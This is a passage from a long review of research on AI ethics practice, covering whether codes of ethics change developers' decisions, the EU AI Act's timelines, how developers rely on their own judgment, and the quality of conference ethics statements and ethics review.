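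The second analysis also found weaknesses in how participants applied individual principles. They usually checked ethical risks one at a time, and their risk assessments generally followed what the researchers call a "do-once-and-forget" approach, which is poorly suited to models that keep learning. Some principles never became requirements. For example, projects often treated human, social and environmental well-being as a general aim that could not be tested, such as improving forecasts of grass growth. The participants were volunteers from one organisation, and they spoke before most developers had begun working with large language models, so the findings may not describe current commercial teams well.

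### Does reading a code of ethics change decisions?

A company might hope to avoid these time-consuming steps by giving its developers a good code of ethics and trusting them to follow it. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) influences ethical decisions, using 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States.

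Participants imagined that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers randomly divided them into two groups. One group read that the ACM code was central to the company's culture and saw a short version of it, with a link to the full text. The control group read only that the company had strong ethical standards. Both groups then considered 11 scenarios, most of them based on questions programmers had posted online. For each scenario, participants chose one of two actions or answered that they were unsure.

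The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups in any scenario, for students or professionals. In one scenario, developers could copy data to a personal drive to work from home. Five of the 49 professionals who had seen the code said they would copy the data, as did 6 of the 56 who had not.

The groups in the experiment were small enough that it could have missed a real effect of moderate size. It therefore does not support the conclusion Hagendorff (2019) drew from it in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, that the effectiveness of ethics codes is "almost zero". In a scenario about intellectual property, 71% of professionals who had seen the code chose the first action, compared with 50% of the control group. A single gap of that size can easily arise by chance among so many comparisons, and it was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for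 this. Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the researchers, described the result more carefully than Hagendorff in an NC State press release (2018), saying that they "were unable to find any effect".

The control group had also read that the company valued ethics, so the experiment compared a specific code with a general reminder, and both may have influenced people. Participants described what they would do in an imaginary job, where a wrong answer had no consequences for them and no colleague would check their work. In other professions, several experiments have found fewer unethical choices when people saw a code, and others have found no effect.

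One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions only during inspections. In an unplanned comparison, none of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had agreed to write the cheating software, and students who did not mention it were significantly more willing to write it. Real cases may therefore influence developers more than general rules do, although students who follow such news may already differ from those who do not.

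Later experiments are scarce. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, two included controlled experiments and 106 used interviews. The 2018 experiment gives companies good reason to doubt that publishing a code is enough. It did not include requirements, tests or launch approvals, so it is not evidence against them.

### When the law requires it

Legislation gives companies a stronger reason to complete the steps, because a regulator can demand evidence and impose fines. The European Union's AI Act, the most ambitious example, sorts AI systems by risk and requires the makers of high-risk systems to manage risks, govern their data, keep technical documentation, record events automatically, and allow human oversight. Some uses of AI in employment count as high-risk, and the hiring model very probably would too.

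As of December 2026, these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the date for employment and several other fields to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. AI inside regulated products such as medical devices has until August 2028. A European company can therefore build its hiring model to the high-risk standard now or wait another year. Existing laws on discrimination and data protection apply in the meantime.

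Other parts of the Act are already in force. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists bans on certain uses and duties for companies that make general-purpose models. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, says that transparency duties have generally applied since 2 August 2026. A ban on systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent followed on 2 December.

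The amendment also makes it easier to compare selection rates by ethnicity, which European law treats as especially sensitive. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendment extends the legal basis for using personal data to detect certain kinds of bias. The Act does not set a minimum ratio of selection rates, so the company still has to choose its own measure and threshold.

*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes how developers handled such legal duties at a small startup that makes AI software for training and supporting industrial workers. The company's products are not high-risk, but its leaders wanted to prepare. Jarvers, who was also the company's AI governance officer, reduced the relevant parts of the Act to 14 requirements. In November 2025, three AI engineers, four other developers and a product owner spent 90 minutes working out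 how to meet them.

The participants split into three groups, noted what the company already did, and proposed further steps. Then they placed every proposal on a chart of impact against effort. The researchers and the chief technology officer turned the results into a 12-month plan and put the tasks into the software the developers used for their ordinary work, so a legal duty became a ticket with the same format as a bug report. The researchers followed three tasks over the next eight weeks.

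| Task | Time spent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Record what the AI system does | About 32 person-hours | Developers could trace errors that customers reported, but the records identified the customer's organisation and not the individual user |
| Check that users know they are dealing with AI | About 2 hours | The existing design was sufficient, so the team only had to document it |
| Draw diagrams for the technical documentation | About 8 hours | The diagrams covered part of the requirement, and developers saw negligible value in them beyond compliance |

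The developers cared most about requirements that helped users or themselves. They already wanted better records for fixing errors. Even so, the recording system had technical problems on its first day, and the chief technology officer allowed only one more day because a customer deadline was near. The participants rated formal risk management and technical documentation low because they thought these mainly served auditors. They also rated data governance low, which is worrying for the hiring example because the Act's data governance rules are the ones that require companies to look for bias in their data.

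Data governance was difficult because the rules were unclear, and this also complicated the documentation. The startup did not train its own models and struggled to work out what data governance meant for it. The EU had promised small companies a simplified template for technical documentation, but 20 months after the Act became law, it had not published one.

After the workshop, two participants wrote that they now saw governance as a possible source of improvements, and four preferred to make such decisions jointly with the governance officer. But seven of the eight still agreed that governance competes with product quality for time and resources. The participants also gave their names on the survey, which a colleague with a stake in the workshop's success would read. The study shows that developers can turn legal text into ordinary engineering work with modest effort, and it shows which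 parts they are likely to do grudgingly. But with one company and no comparison group, it cannot show that the workshop worked better than simply assigning the same tickets.

### Rules that a company can rewrite

Where no law applies, a company can change its own guidelines. Google published its AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. The principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

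On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, announced the change in a blog post. They cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead AI development. In the new principles, Google promises appropriate human oversight and due diligence, in line with social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

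Google's revision replaced the specific prohibitions in its 2018 guideline with a general commitment that requires more interpretation. In 2024, a Google engineer asked to work on a weapon could have pointed to a published rule against it. Since the change, the engineer would have to argue that the particular project violates human rights or lacks proper oversight, and managers could disagree. Guidelines do need updating as technology changes, and the 2018 version predated chatbots used by hundreds of millions of people.

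## When do developers rely on their own judgment?

Developers rely on their own judgment when no rule covers a decision, when a rule is too vague to settle it, when principles conflict, or when nobody else has noticed an ethical issue. In interviews, they say they mostly turn for help to colleagues, who often have no more training in ethics than they do.

Griffin, Green and Welie (2024) interviewed 40 developers around the world between February and October 2022 for *The ethical wisdom of AI developers*. One, who worked in robotics, said that there are no explicit guidelines and that nobody asks during development how developers considered ethics. The developer said they have to explain their choices if people complain later.

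A vague rule can also leave developers to rely on their own judgment. Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, quote a participant who called their company "highly, highly ethical" and said its motto drove its work. The motto was an acronym, and the participant could not remember what all the letters stood for.

One researcher interviewed by Griffin and colleagues faced a conflict between principles. The researcher wanted to check that a product worked equally well for people of every race, but the company had no data on race because earlier guidance had advised against collecting it unnecessarily. The team could infer users' race from other data, but that would raise another privacy problem. Principles can also conflict with personal and team values. Pant and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Varanasi and Goyal interviewed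 23 practitioners at 10 organisations and found that these conflicts made several principles, including fairness and privacy, difficult to apply.

Issues that nobody notices are the hardest to study, because developers cannot describe them in an interview. For example, developers of software for detecting human trafficking have to decide which features of an online advertisement suggest trafficking. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) cites research showing that some of the features used to detect trafficking also appear in advertisements for consensual sex work, and that proposed signs of forced labour appear in ordinary job advertisements for migrants. Choosing the features looks like routine data work, so developers may not notice that it can affect whom the police investigate.

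### How developers notice ethical issues

Most of the 40 developers knew about the ethical debates in their field. Three were unaware of them, 5 had a vague idea, 22 could name specific issues and explain why they mattered, and 10 had a more detailed understanding. Most of those who named specific issues talked about biased data. One recalled that early papers on bias were eye-opening because until then "we were all just running data experiments". Awareness is probably lower among developers in general, since people who volunteer for an interview about ethics tend to be interested in it.

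Developers can also know about a debate without recognising an ethical choice in their own work. The developers described deciding, often alone, which data to keep and what a model should optimise, and they usually regarded these decisions as technical. One described balancing a measure of safety against a measure of fairness at a point that seemed right, which meant deciding how much unfairness users would have to accept in return for safety.

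What people notice also depends on where they work. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed 14 people who design, build, study or govern anti-trafficking AI systems. Police and prosecutors tend to treat trafficking as a crime that requires evidence, support organisations as a harm that requires protection, and companies checking their suppliers as a liability to manage. An investigator might see a false alarm as a wasted lead, while a support worker might worry about the person the software wrongly reported. A lack of commitment cannot easily explain these disagreements, because everyone in the field wants to stop exploitation.

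Do-Ngoc and Carmel found that the participants often had genuine ethical commitments, but only some of their concerns influenced the finished systems. Teams narrowed, postponed or never acted on others. The researchers chose participants for their variety, so the study does not show how common each outcome is. It suggests that telling developers to care more about ethics would not be enough, because people who care can still overlook problems their profession has not taught them to see.

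### Whom they ask for help

Griffin and colleagues asked 37 of the developers whether, in the previous five years, they had been unsure of the ethical thing to do while working with a dataset or model. Twenty-seven said yes. The researchers asked them where they had gone for help, and the others where they would go. The table combines both groups' answers, and most people gave more than one.

| Source of help | Developers |
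|---|---|
| Trusted colleagues or team members | 15 |
| Their manager, or someone higher up | 11 |
| Nowhere to go | 9 |
| Friends and family | 5 |
| Internal or external experts | 4 |
| Mentors | 3 |
| Social media | 3 |
| The community affected by the system | 1 |
| A code of ethics | 0 |

Nobody mentioned a code of ethics. This is consistent with the experiment by McNamara and colleagues, in which seeing a code had no detectable effect on developers' decisions. Codes may still influence developers indirectly, because a few developers consulted experts who write internal guidance and may draw on codes when writing it.

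Asking for help did not always lead to a solution. One developer worked on a model that used only demographic data to set credit limits for bank customers with no credit history. Using their own judgment, the developer noticed that the model set much lower limits for women than for men, but they did not have the authority to fix it. When they told their boss, the boss replied, "it is what it is."

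Another developer said it was very difficult to raise an ethical question without proof, and to get proof when the company restricted access to the system. Developers may get a hearing more easily when they can put numbers to a concern. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, interviewed 75 technologists and activists and found that some ethics practices had gained legitimacy by drawing on the authority of automation and quantification. That favours measurable problems, like the difference in credit limits, over doubts about whether the bank should base lending on demographic data at all.

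Few of the 40 developers had much ethics training to draw on. Sixteen had received some at work, but it covered only research integrity or compliance with rules on privacy and data security. Twelve had received some at university, but only one of them had taken a course devoted to ethics. Eight had educated themselves, and 11 had no training at all. (Some gave more than one answer.) All 38 who were asked thought developers should have ethics training, though many disliked the idea of separate courses and wanted to discuss ethics during their ordinary work, ideally with experts.

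### Who developers think is responsible

In the same interviews, 17 developers said they could pause a project or withdraw part of a product while someone investigated a possible harm. Another 13 said they could only take the matter to a manager, and 7 said they had no such authority. When asked what power developers should have, 16 said they should be able to act directly and 18 said they should only be able to escalate. Many developers therefore didn't want the final say, reasoning that withdrawing a product people already use can also cause harm.

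Orr and Davis asked more broadly who is responsible for the ethics of an AI system. They interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia, seven each from universities, government and private companies. The participants accepted some of the responsibility but assigned much of it to others.

Participants usually started with the law. One said the first question is whether something is legal, and that the question of whether it is ethical is so nebulous that it is merely "nice to think about". Another said that when the law requires something, chief executives don't have to justify it to shareholders as an ethical choice. Within the law, participants looked to their employer's norms and to clients, who in this study include customers, senior executives and funders of academic research. Clients could set goals but often did not understand the technology well enough to know what those goals would involve.

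The practitioners saw themselves as responsible for deciding how to carry out a request. One said there is always someone "telling you what to do, not how to do it". For example, a client may ask for more clicks and leave the developer to work out which content will attract them. One participant admitted to making trade-offs naively, based on their own experience, without understanding how those trade-offs affected other people. Another wanted to improve a system but had only an afternoon to spend on it.

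Participants shifted some of the responsibility for released systems to users and to the systems themselves. One compared AI developers to gun makers, who supply a weapon that someone else fires. Others pointed out that a system that learns can behave in ways its designers did not foresee. But a developer who knows this can test the system for longer or monitor it after release, so unpredictability is a weak excuse for doing neither.

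Each of these claims is reasonable, since clients do set goals and users do misuse products, but together they can result in nobody acting. Managers in the survey by Baldwin and colleagues most often held the development team and upper management responsible, while the practitioners in Australia pointed to clients and the law. A security specialist who answered the survey wrote that they tried to use common sense, but that other departments handled ethical concerns.

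More recent interviews suggest that some practitioners would prefer firmer rules to being left alone. For the doctoral dissertation *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine practitioners about bias in AI. They attributed bias to historical inequality, design assumptions that leave people out, and pressure to work quickly. They described their companies' fairness frameworks as fragmented and unevenly applied, and said they often had to justify time spent on fairness to people concerned with deadlines and budgets. Several thought common standards, such as those in the EU's AI Act, would give them the direction they lacked. The sample is too small to represent the industry.

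### Why researchers postpone the question

Academic researchers usually have more freedom than product developers to decide what they work on, but they don't necessarily use it to consider possible harms. For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer science researchers, nine of whom worked mainly in AI, at 10 North American universities. The interviews covered unintended consequences, meaning a technology's side effects on society, including those its creators could have foreseen.

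All 20 thought it was important to consider such consequences, and 18 had experienced them in their own work. Yet Do and colleagues found that none looked for consequences proactively as part of their research. Ten said they did not spend enough time thinking about the subject, and four said they spent none. They considered it when a grant application, ethics form or conference required them to, or after something had gone wrong. One team released a demonstration of a language system, expecting little interest, and received more than a million inputs designed to make it fail. A team member spent nights fixing it and answering critics on Twitter.

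The participants said they waited partly because they had no method for predicting consequences. None had used existing brainstorming tools, such as card sets that prompt designers to think about who might be affected. They also cited pressure to publish. One professor said AI researchers can start a project and write a paper within three months, which leaves little time for a question that may have no clear answer.

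Other reasons were more questionable. Some participants trusted their institutional review board to identify harms, although US boards do not consider a technology's later effects on society. Others thought their good intentions made harm unlikely. One said it made no sense to worry about negative consequences because their research was designed to reduce an existing problem. But such research can also have harmful uses. For example, a tool built to detect abusive messages could help a government find its critics.

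Junior researchers often relied on their supervisors to notice problems, while several professors believed that ethics courses had prepared their students to do so, so each group could assume that the other was checking. None of the 20 participants had a routine for anticipating harm, but supervisors sometimes intervened using their informal judgment. One participant recalled that, at the start of their doctorate, a supervisor had rejected an idea because of its possible harmful uses.

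### The case for judgment

The strongest reason to rely on judgment is that people write rules before they know the details of a case. The advice against collecting race data, for example, came before companies were expected to check that their products work equally well for everyone. Someone who knows the product can weigh privacy against fairness better than someone writing a general rule. However, developers understand the data and the model but often know little about the lives of the people affected. Only one of the 40 developers Griffin and colleagues interviewed would have asked those people for help.

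Griffin and colleagues argue that developers need what Aristotle called practical wisdom, the ability to find the right thing to do in a particular situation. People acquire it through experience, study, reflection and good advice. On this view, a developer must know a good deal about fairness before building it into a system. The researchers believe that developers generally have the will to act ethically but lack the skill, and they recommend including ethical problems in every computer science course.

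Practical wisdom may be hard to acquire on the job. A doctor often finds out whether a patient recovered, but a developer who sets the cut-off score in hiring software seldom meets the applicants it rejects. This may help explain why more experienced developers in the 2024 survey did not report considering ethics noticeably more often. Practical wisdom is a reasonable aim for training, but a company cannot assume that its senior engineers already have it.

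Developers also have only their own judgment to rely on when a problem is new. Nobody could have written a rule about biased training data before someone recognised the problem, but most developers missed it at first even though they were free to use their judgment. A sensible approach is to rely on judgment for the first case and then write down what the developers learned, so that the next team does not need an equally observant member to notice the problem.

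### The case against judgment

When developers rely on their own judgment, similar users may get different treatment depending on who built the system. A developer who has studied discrimination may check a credit model for differences between men and women, while a colleague without that training may check only its accuracy. More training would reduce this difference. Replacing judgment with rules would not remove it, because developers can also misuse formal fairness measures that they don't understand, as the review by Deng and colleagues showed.

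Asking colleagues is a weaker safeguard when they share the developer's blind spots. About three quarters of the practitioners interviewed by Orr and Davis were men and about 85% were white, which the researchers say reflects the field. A professor interviewed by Do and colleagues said a lack of diversity in a research team had led to a result that users found "deeply offensive". The people who write guidelines have blind spots too, so the solution is to involve people with different experience, whichever method a company uses. Even colleagues in other jobs can help. In the survey by Baldwin and colleagues, 10 of 15 testers tested results for vulnerable groups, a method few developers chose.

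Developers also have personal interests in the outcome. A developer who delays a launch can lose a bonus, a promotion or colleagues' goodwill. One of the 40 developers, a robotics researcher, worried that members of their own community would eventually lose their jobs because of the research. The researcher sought no advice about this, because the rewards were for inventions and publications, and the only advice available was on how to make the grant proposal sound good. But a company that writes its own rules also has an interest in the launch, usually a larger one. Some developers do act against their own interests. Three of the four who knew what was right but were prevented from doing it left their team or company.

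The most serious objection to relying on personal judgment is that it usually leaves no record. Suppose a developer removes applicants' postcodes from hiring software because they reveal ethnicity, and then leaves the company. The next developer finds that postcodes improve the predictions and puts them back, unaware that anyone had a reason to remove them. Hundreds of people may work on a large system over its lifetime, so this can happen many times.

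Developers could prevent much of this by writing a few sentences about what they decided, why, and whom they asked. In Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, Griffin makes a related argument that the companies that deploy AI or their chief executives should be legally responsible, but that developers should still have to account for their choices. A written reason lets someone else disagree with a choice and correct it. Recording reasons answers the objection better than banning personal judgment would, because no set of rules can cover every decision about data and models.

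### What confidence shows

In the 2024 survey, 64.1% of developers were at least moderately confident in their ethical decisions, including 25.2% who were extremely confident. Another 23.0% were somewhat confident. These figures measure only confidence, and nobody checked whether the decisions were good. Two equally confident developers could make opposite choices about what counts as fair in the hiring software described earlier.

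Baldwin and colleagues also tested whether developers who were more familiar with ethics principles were more confident. They found some sign of a link (p = 0.005), but it did not meet the stricter threshold of 0.0031 they used because they ran 16 tests. Even a clear link would be hard to interpret, since developers rated their own familiarity and confidence.

Doubt is equally hard to interpret. Ten of the developers told Griffin and colleagues that they had not been unsure in the previous five years. They may have been skilled or had straightforward projects, but they may also have missed problems that would have troubled someone else. The 27 who had been unsure at least knew that they faced a difficult choice.

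Interview studies seldom try to settle which explanation is right. In the interviews for *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), people who work with AI agents went through increasingly difficult scenarios and were asked to explain their reasoning. The interviewers told participants that this was not a test and that there were no right answers. This approach encourages people to speak openly, but it doesn't measure how good their judgment is.

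Researchers can check some parts of ethical judgment against known answers. For example, they could give developers a credit model that lends less to women, without mentioning the problem, and record who finds it before approving the release. If they also asked each developer how confident they were, they could see whether more confident developers found the problem more often.

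## What do researchers write in ethics statements, and why?

Developers seldom have to record their ethical reasoning, but several AI conferences ask researchers to publish theirs in an ethics statement. Most statements are about a paragraph long and mention familiar concerns such as bias and privacy. A few are thorough, while others consist of phrases that would fit almost any paper. Researchers say the task is vague, and many doubt that anyone takes the statements into account.

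An ethics statement can cover how the researchers did the work, such as whether participants consented, who funded it, and whether the data identifies anyone. It can also cover what may happen afterwards, including who might use the method, for what purpose, and whom it could harm. Predicting these consequences is much harder than describing work the researchers have already done, especially when a general method has many possible uses. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) points out that computer scientists typically have no training in making such predictions.

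### From a compulsory statement to a checklist

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in AI, made statements compulsory in 2020. Authors had to discuss the ethical aspects and future societal consequences of their work, both good and bad. The rule resembled a 2018 proposal by Hecht and colleagues, who wanted conference review to consider the harm computing research might do. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and authors could write that the requirement did not apply if their paper was very theoretical.

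*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) describes the official NeurIPS guidance as brief and partly contradictory. NeurIPS promised not to reject a paper solely because of its statement, but also warned that it might reject papers on ethical grounds.

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers concluded, partly from a survey of authors, that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how to discuss it. One checklist item asked whether authors had discussed any potential negative societal impacts of their work. This discussion now counted towards the page limit. NeurIPS allowed an extra page to compensate, but authors could use it for something else, such as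 another experiment.

Three leading machine learning conferences had different rules for 2026. Besides NeurIPS, they were ICLR, which stands for International Conference on Learning Representations, and ICML, which stands for International Conference on Machine Learning. NeurIPS (2026) set out its rules in a handbook, and ICML in its call for papers.

| Conference | What authors must do | Space |
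|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Complete a checklist and consider negative impacts; a separate section is optional | Any discussion must fit within the page limit |
| ICML | Include an impact statement, which may be a stock text | Outside the page limit |
| ICLR | Nothing, but authors whose work raises ethical questions are encouraged to add a statement | Outside the page limit, up to one page |

ICML is the only one of the three that requires a statement, but it supplies two sentences that many authors can use instead of writing their own. In them, authors state that they aim to advance machine learning and that their work has many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". They may copy this word for word when the consequences are already well established in the field. ICML encourages them to consider whether their paper needs more, and reminds them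 that the statement will be visible if a reviewer later raises an ethics flag. Its *Research Ethics* page asks authors to discuss risks directly associated with their methods, data or application, but not every speculative use of a general-purpose method.

ICLR has kept its ethics statement optional for 2027, but its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to include a section on how they used AI.

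Language-processing conferences combine several of these methods. ACL Rolling Review, which handles review for many of them, requires a section on limitations and allows one on ethics, neither of which counts towards the page limit. Authors also complete a checklist on responsible research. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), the organisers have published the completed checklist with each accepted paper since the EMNLP conference in 2025, so readers can check the answers against the paper.

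Researchers can give a short answer without evading the question. NeurIPS's current checklist asks whether a paper discusses both positive and negative societal impacts. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026), a theoretical paper about how well models perform on new data, the researchers answered that they knew of no direct path from their measure to a specific societal impact. They had tested it only on standard image collections. A longer answer would probably have added little.

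### A stock statement and a specific one

Suppose that researchers have invented a method for ranking job applications. They could write this:

> Our method could make recruitment more efficient. As with any machine learning system, biases in the training data may lead to unfair outcomes, and we encourage practitioners to use the method responsibly.

Or they could write this:

> We trained the model on 40,000 applications to one retailer, and treated an interview invitation as the sign of a good applicant. When we added a two-year career gap to otherwise identical applications, 31% of those on the shortlist dropped off it. This would particularly affect people who have taken time out to care for children. We had no data on ethnicity, so we could not compare ethnic groups. We are releasing the code but not the trained model.

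The stock statement is true, but with one word changed it would fit a paper on medical scans. It does not identify who might lose out or what the researchers did about it. A reader of the specific statement learns which applicants are at risk, how large the effect is and what nobody has tested. Another team could repeat the career-gap test and find that the researchers were wrong.

The specific statement also takes much more work, because the researchers had to run an experiment before they could write it. They could write the stock version in five minutes on the day of the deadline. ICML says that research on hiring algorithms, for example, should acknowledge the risk of bias and ideally analyse it, so neither ICML's stock text nor the invented one would be enough for this paper.

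### What authors wrote in 2020

The 2020 requirement applied to every accepted paper, and Ashurst and colleagues collected all 1,898 statements. The average statement was 169 words long, or about seven sentences, and half had 138 words or fewer. The shortest read "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3 and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Some of that paper's contributors had worked mainly on these questions.

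About 10% of papers effectively opted out. The researchers read every statement of 60 words or fewer to identify them, and found 74 ambiguous. The share could be from 7% to 11%, depending on how those are classified.

Opt-out rates and statement length varied widely with the subject of the paper. A quarter of theory papers opted out, compared with 2% of papers on applications and 1% of those on social aspects of machine learning. Statements averaged 117 words in theory papers and 211 in papers on social aspects. The differences between authors in universities and companies were much smaller. Statements averaged 182 words when all the authors had US affiliations and 135 when all had Chinese affiliations. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that attitudes to ethics may differ between the two groups, but also that writing in English takes some authors more effort.

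Length is a poor measure of quality, so it helps to know what the statements covered. Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of them in random order and grouped the consequences mentioned into themes. The counts below include both benefits and harms.

| Theme | Statements | Typical point |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 90 (30%) | Faster training saves time, money or energy |
| Bias and fairness | 72 (24%) | Unrepresentative data may disadvantage some groups |
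| Robustness and reliability | 64 (21%) | A system may withstand attacks, or fail where safety matters |
| Privacy | 58 (19%) | Data can stay on a person's device, or surveillance may become easier |
| Use in more settings | 46 (15%) | The method may work on other problems |
| Accuracy | 38 (13%) | Users get better predictions |
| Interpretability | 31 (10%) | People can, or cannot, see why a model gave a result |
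| Environment | 30 (10%) | Computing uses energy |
| Work | 19 (6%) | Automation raises productivity or replaces jobs |
| Media | 18 (6%) | People may create convincing fake images |
| Wider access | 17 (6%) | Smaller organisations can use the technology |

The most common theme was efficiency, which engineers want anyway, and authors did not always explain how it would affect society. Some statements contained only benefits. One team wrote that "no one is put at disadvantage from this research". Ashurst and colleagues also found more synonyms of "positive" than of "negative" (4.6 and 3.6 per statement), though they call this a crude measure. An author can describe a benefit without using any such word, for example by writing that a method could help doctors.

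Authors could be vague even about harms they acknowledged. In a paper on removing noise from images, they warned that failures could lead to "biases" in later applications but did not explain what kind. By contrast, a team working on genetic risk scores explained that most of the underlying studies used people of European ancestry. The scores are therefore more accurate for those people, which could widen health disparities.

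Researchers could be specific about consequences even when their work was theoretical. In 30 of the 300 statements, they described possible consequences of theoretical work, such as better tools for preventing leaks of private information. In another 27, they indicated that their work had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences because it was theoretical.

### Why many statements are thin

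Many authors spent little time on their statements and expected them to have no effect. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) reports a survey of 50 researchers, 37 of whom had submitted papers to NeurIPS that year. The vast majority of the 37 spent less than two hours on their statement, and 31 wrote it without help from outside the team. More than three quarters believed that the statements had no influence on reviewers, and almost 90% thought it unclear how reviewers would assess them.

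Some survey respondents felt unqualified to judge the effects of their work, and others resented being asked. One wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Respondents volunteered after finding the survey through mailing lists and social media, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

When asked what would have helped them, 92% of respondents chose examples of statements. But one respondent predicted that statements would become a formality because authors could look at previous years' papers for "inspiration". A good example can teach careful authors how to describe a risk, though hurried authors can simply copy it.

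Four years later, researchers told Baldwin and colleagues about similar problems. Of those who answered a question on the challenges of writing ethics statements, 60% chose the difficulty of addressing all ethics principles and 50% chose a lack of clear guidelines. At most 22 researchers answered, so the percentages represent at most 13 and 11 people. Conferences don't usually ask authors to cover every principle, so some respondents may have been attempting more than they needed to, which would also be a sign of unclear instructions.

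Twelve researchers described what they consider when writing a statement. One mentioned being open about the group's funding, and another listed the model's intended use and how the team had collected its data. A third wrote, "Honestly I lie", and admitted to reusing variations of the same two sentences to deny that the work posed any risk. This researcher called the section "an annoyance at best" and believed that nobody considers the real risks.

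That answer shows that false ethics statements exist, but not how common they are. Even if the twelve were a random sample, one case in twelve would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 2% to 35%. Others may also have written false statements without admitting it, even in an anonymous survey.

Authors may also avoid mentioning risks that could embarrass their employer or expose it to legal claims, as Prunkl and colleagues warned. There is some evidence of this in AI music, where companies have trained models on other people's recordings. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined 25 prominent papers, 20 of which had at least one author from industry. Thirteen papers had some form of ethics statement, but only two mentioned possible copyright infringement. At a 2024 conference on music technology, 13 of 29 substantive statements mentioned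 it. The samples are small, so the difference could be due to chance, but it is in the direction one would expect if companies were wary of the subject.

### Does a compulsory statement make researchers think?

Prunkl and colleagues set out the case for requiring statements. Researchers know the limitations of their own methods and can often foresee applications before anyone else. If they have to write these down, policymakers and other researchers get an earlier warning. Researchers who have to consider possible harms for every paper may also eventually choose different projects.

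The interviews by Do and colleagues support part of this argument, because some computer scientists did consider unintended consequences when a conference or funder required it. In 2020, three quarters of theory papers included at least an attempt at a statement, although NeurIPS had told researchers they could opt out if their work was very theoretical. Some researchers surveyed by Abuhamad and Rheault also said that the thinking was the most valuable part. But none of these studies measured whether researchers changed their work afterwards.

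Prunkl and colleagues also warn that when ethics statements are required, authors may treat ethics as a formality to complete after the research, and readers may assume that somebody has checked for harm when nobody has. Authors may also write poor statements if they get too little guidance and fall back on stock phrases if they get too much.

In 2024, the International Society for Music Information Retrieval conference offered authors an optional extra page for ethics. Barnett and colleagues found that only 37 of 133 papers used it. Six of those only reported that an institutional review board had approved the project, and two others did not discuss ethical implications. That left 29 of the 133 papers (22%) that did.

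New Interfaces for Musical Expression, a conference on musical instruments and performance, requires an ethics statement. Of its 50 papers from 2024 and 2025 that mentioned AI, 49 included one. Few statements went beyond subjects such as funding, conflicts of interest and consent, which the conference had told authors to cover. The shallow statements may therefore reflect the instructions as much as the authors' attitudes. Some authors also discussed ethics elsewhere in their papers.

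Requiring a statement therefore seems to get more people to write something, while the depth depends on the questions and on what the authors know. Earlier evidence from nanoscience supports this. Owen and Goldberg, whose work Prunkl and colleagues summarise, studied nanoscientists who had to list the possible environmental, health and societal risks of their projects when applying for UK research funding. Very few covered environmental effects, and none covered future effects on society. Most listed minor risks, such as laboratory safety. Applicants later said they felt "out of their depth", and those who had gone further had involved specialists from other disciplines.

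Better incentives might help too. In its 2026 review form, which appears in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), ICML tells reviewers that authors should be rewarded for being open about negative societal impact. But an author who doubts that reviewers will follow this advice still has a reason to write a stock statement, because a specific admission gives reviewers more to criticise.

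Barnett and colleagues want music conferences to make a separate ethics page compulsory, and suggest collecting it a week before the full paper is due. That might prevent some last-minute copying. But a week leaves researchers little time to run a new experiment, such as the career-gap test in the invented example, and no time to choose different training data. They would have time for both if a funder asked about harms before the project began.

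## Does peer review change the research it criticises?

Conference review tends to change what researchers write more than what they do. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) traced 446 papers that ICLR reviewers had flagged on ethical grounds and that later appeared elsewhere instead. The researchers had changed the methods or procedures in question in only 76 of them (17%). That figure needs several qualifications, but other evidence from conferences suggests the same pattern. Colleagues and employers can step in earlier, when the work is easier to change, but they leave few public records of what they achieve.

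### From flag to decision

Conference reviewers read papers mainly for technical quality. At NeurIPS, a reviewer who notices an ethical problem ticks a box on the review form and picks a category, such as privacy or discrimination. Specialists then review that concern. Bengio, Raji and colleagues explain in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (2021) that the organisers recruited 105 ethics reviewers for that year's conference, many from outside machine learning, and assigned two to each flagged paper. Authors can reply to the specialists, but in 2021 they answered only 140 of the 452 ethics reviews (31%).

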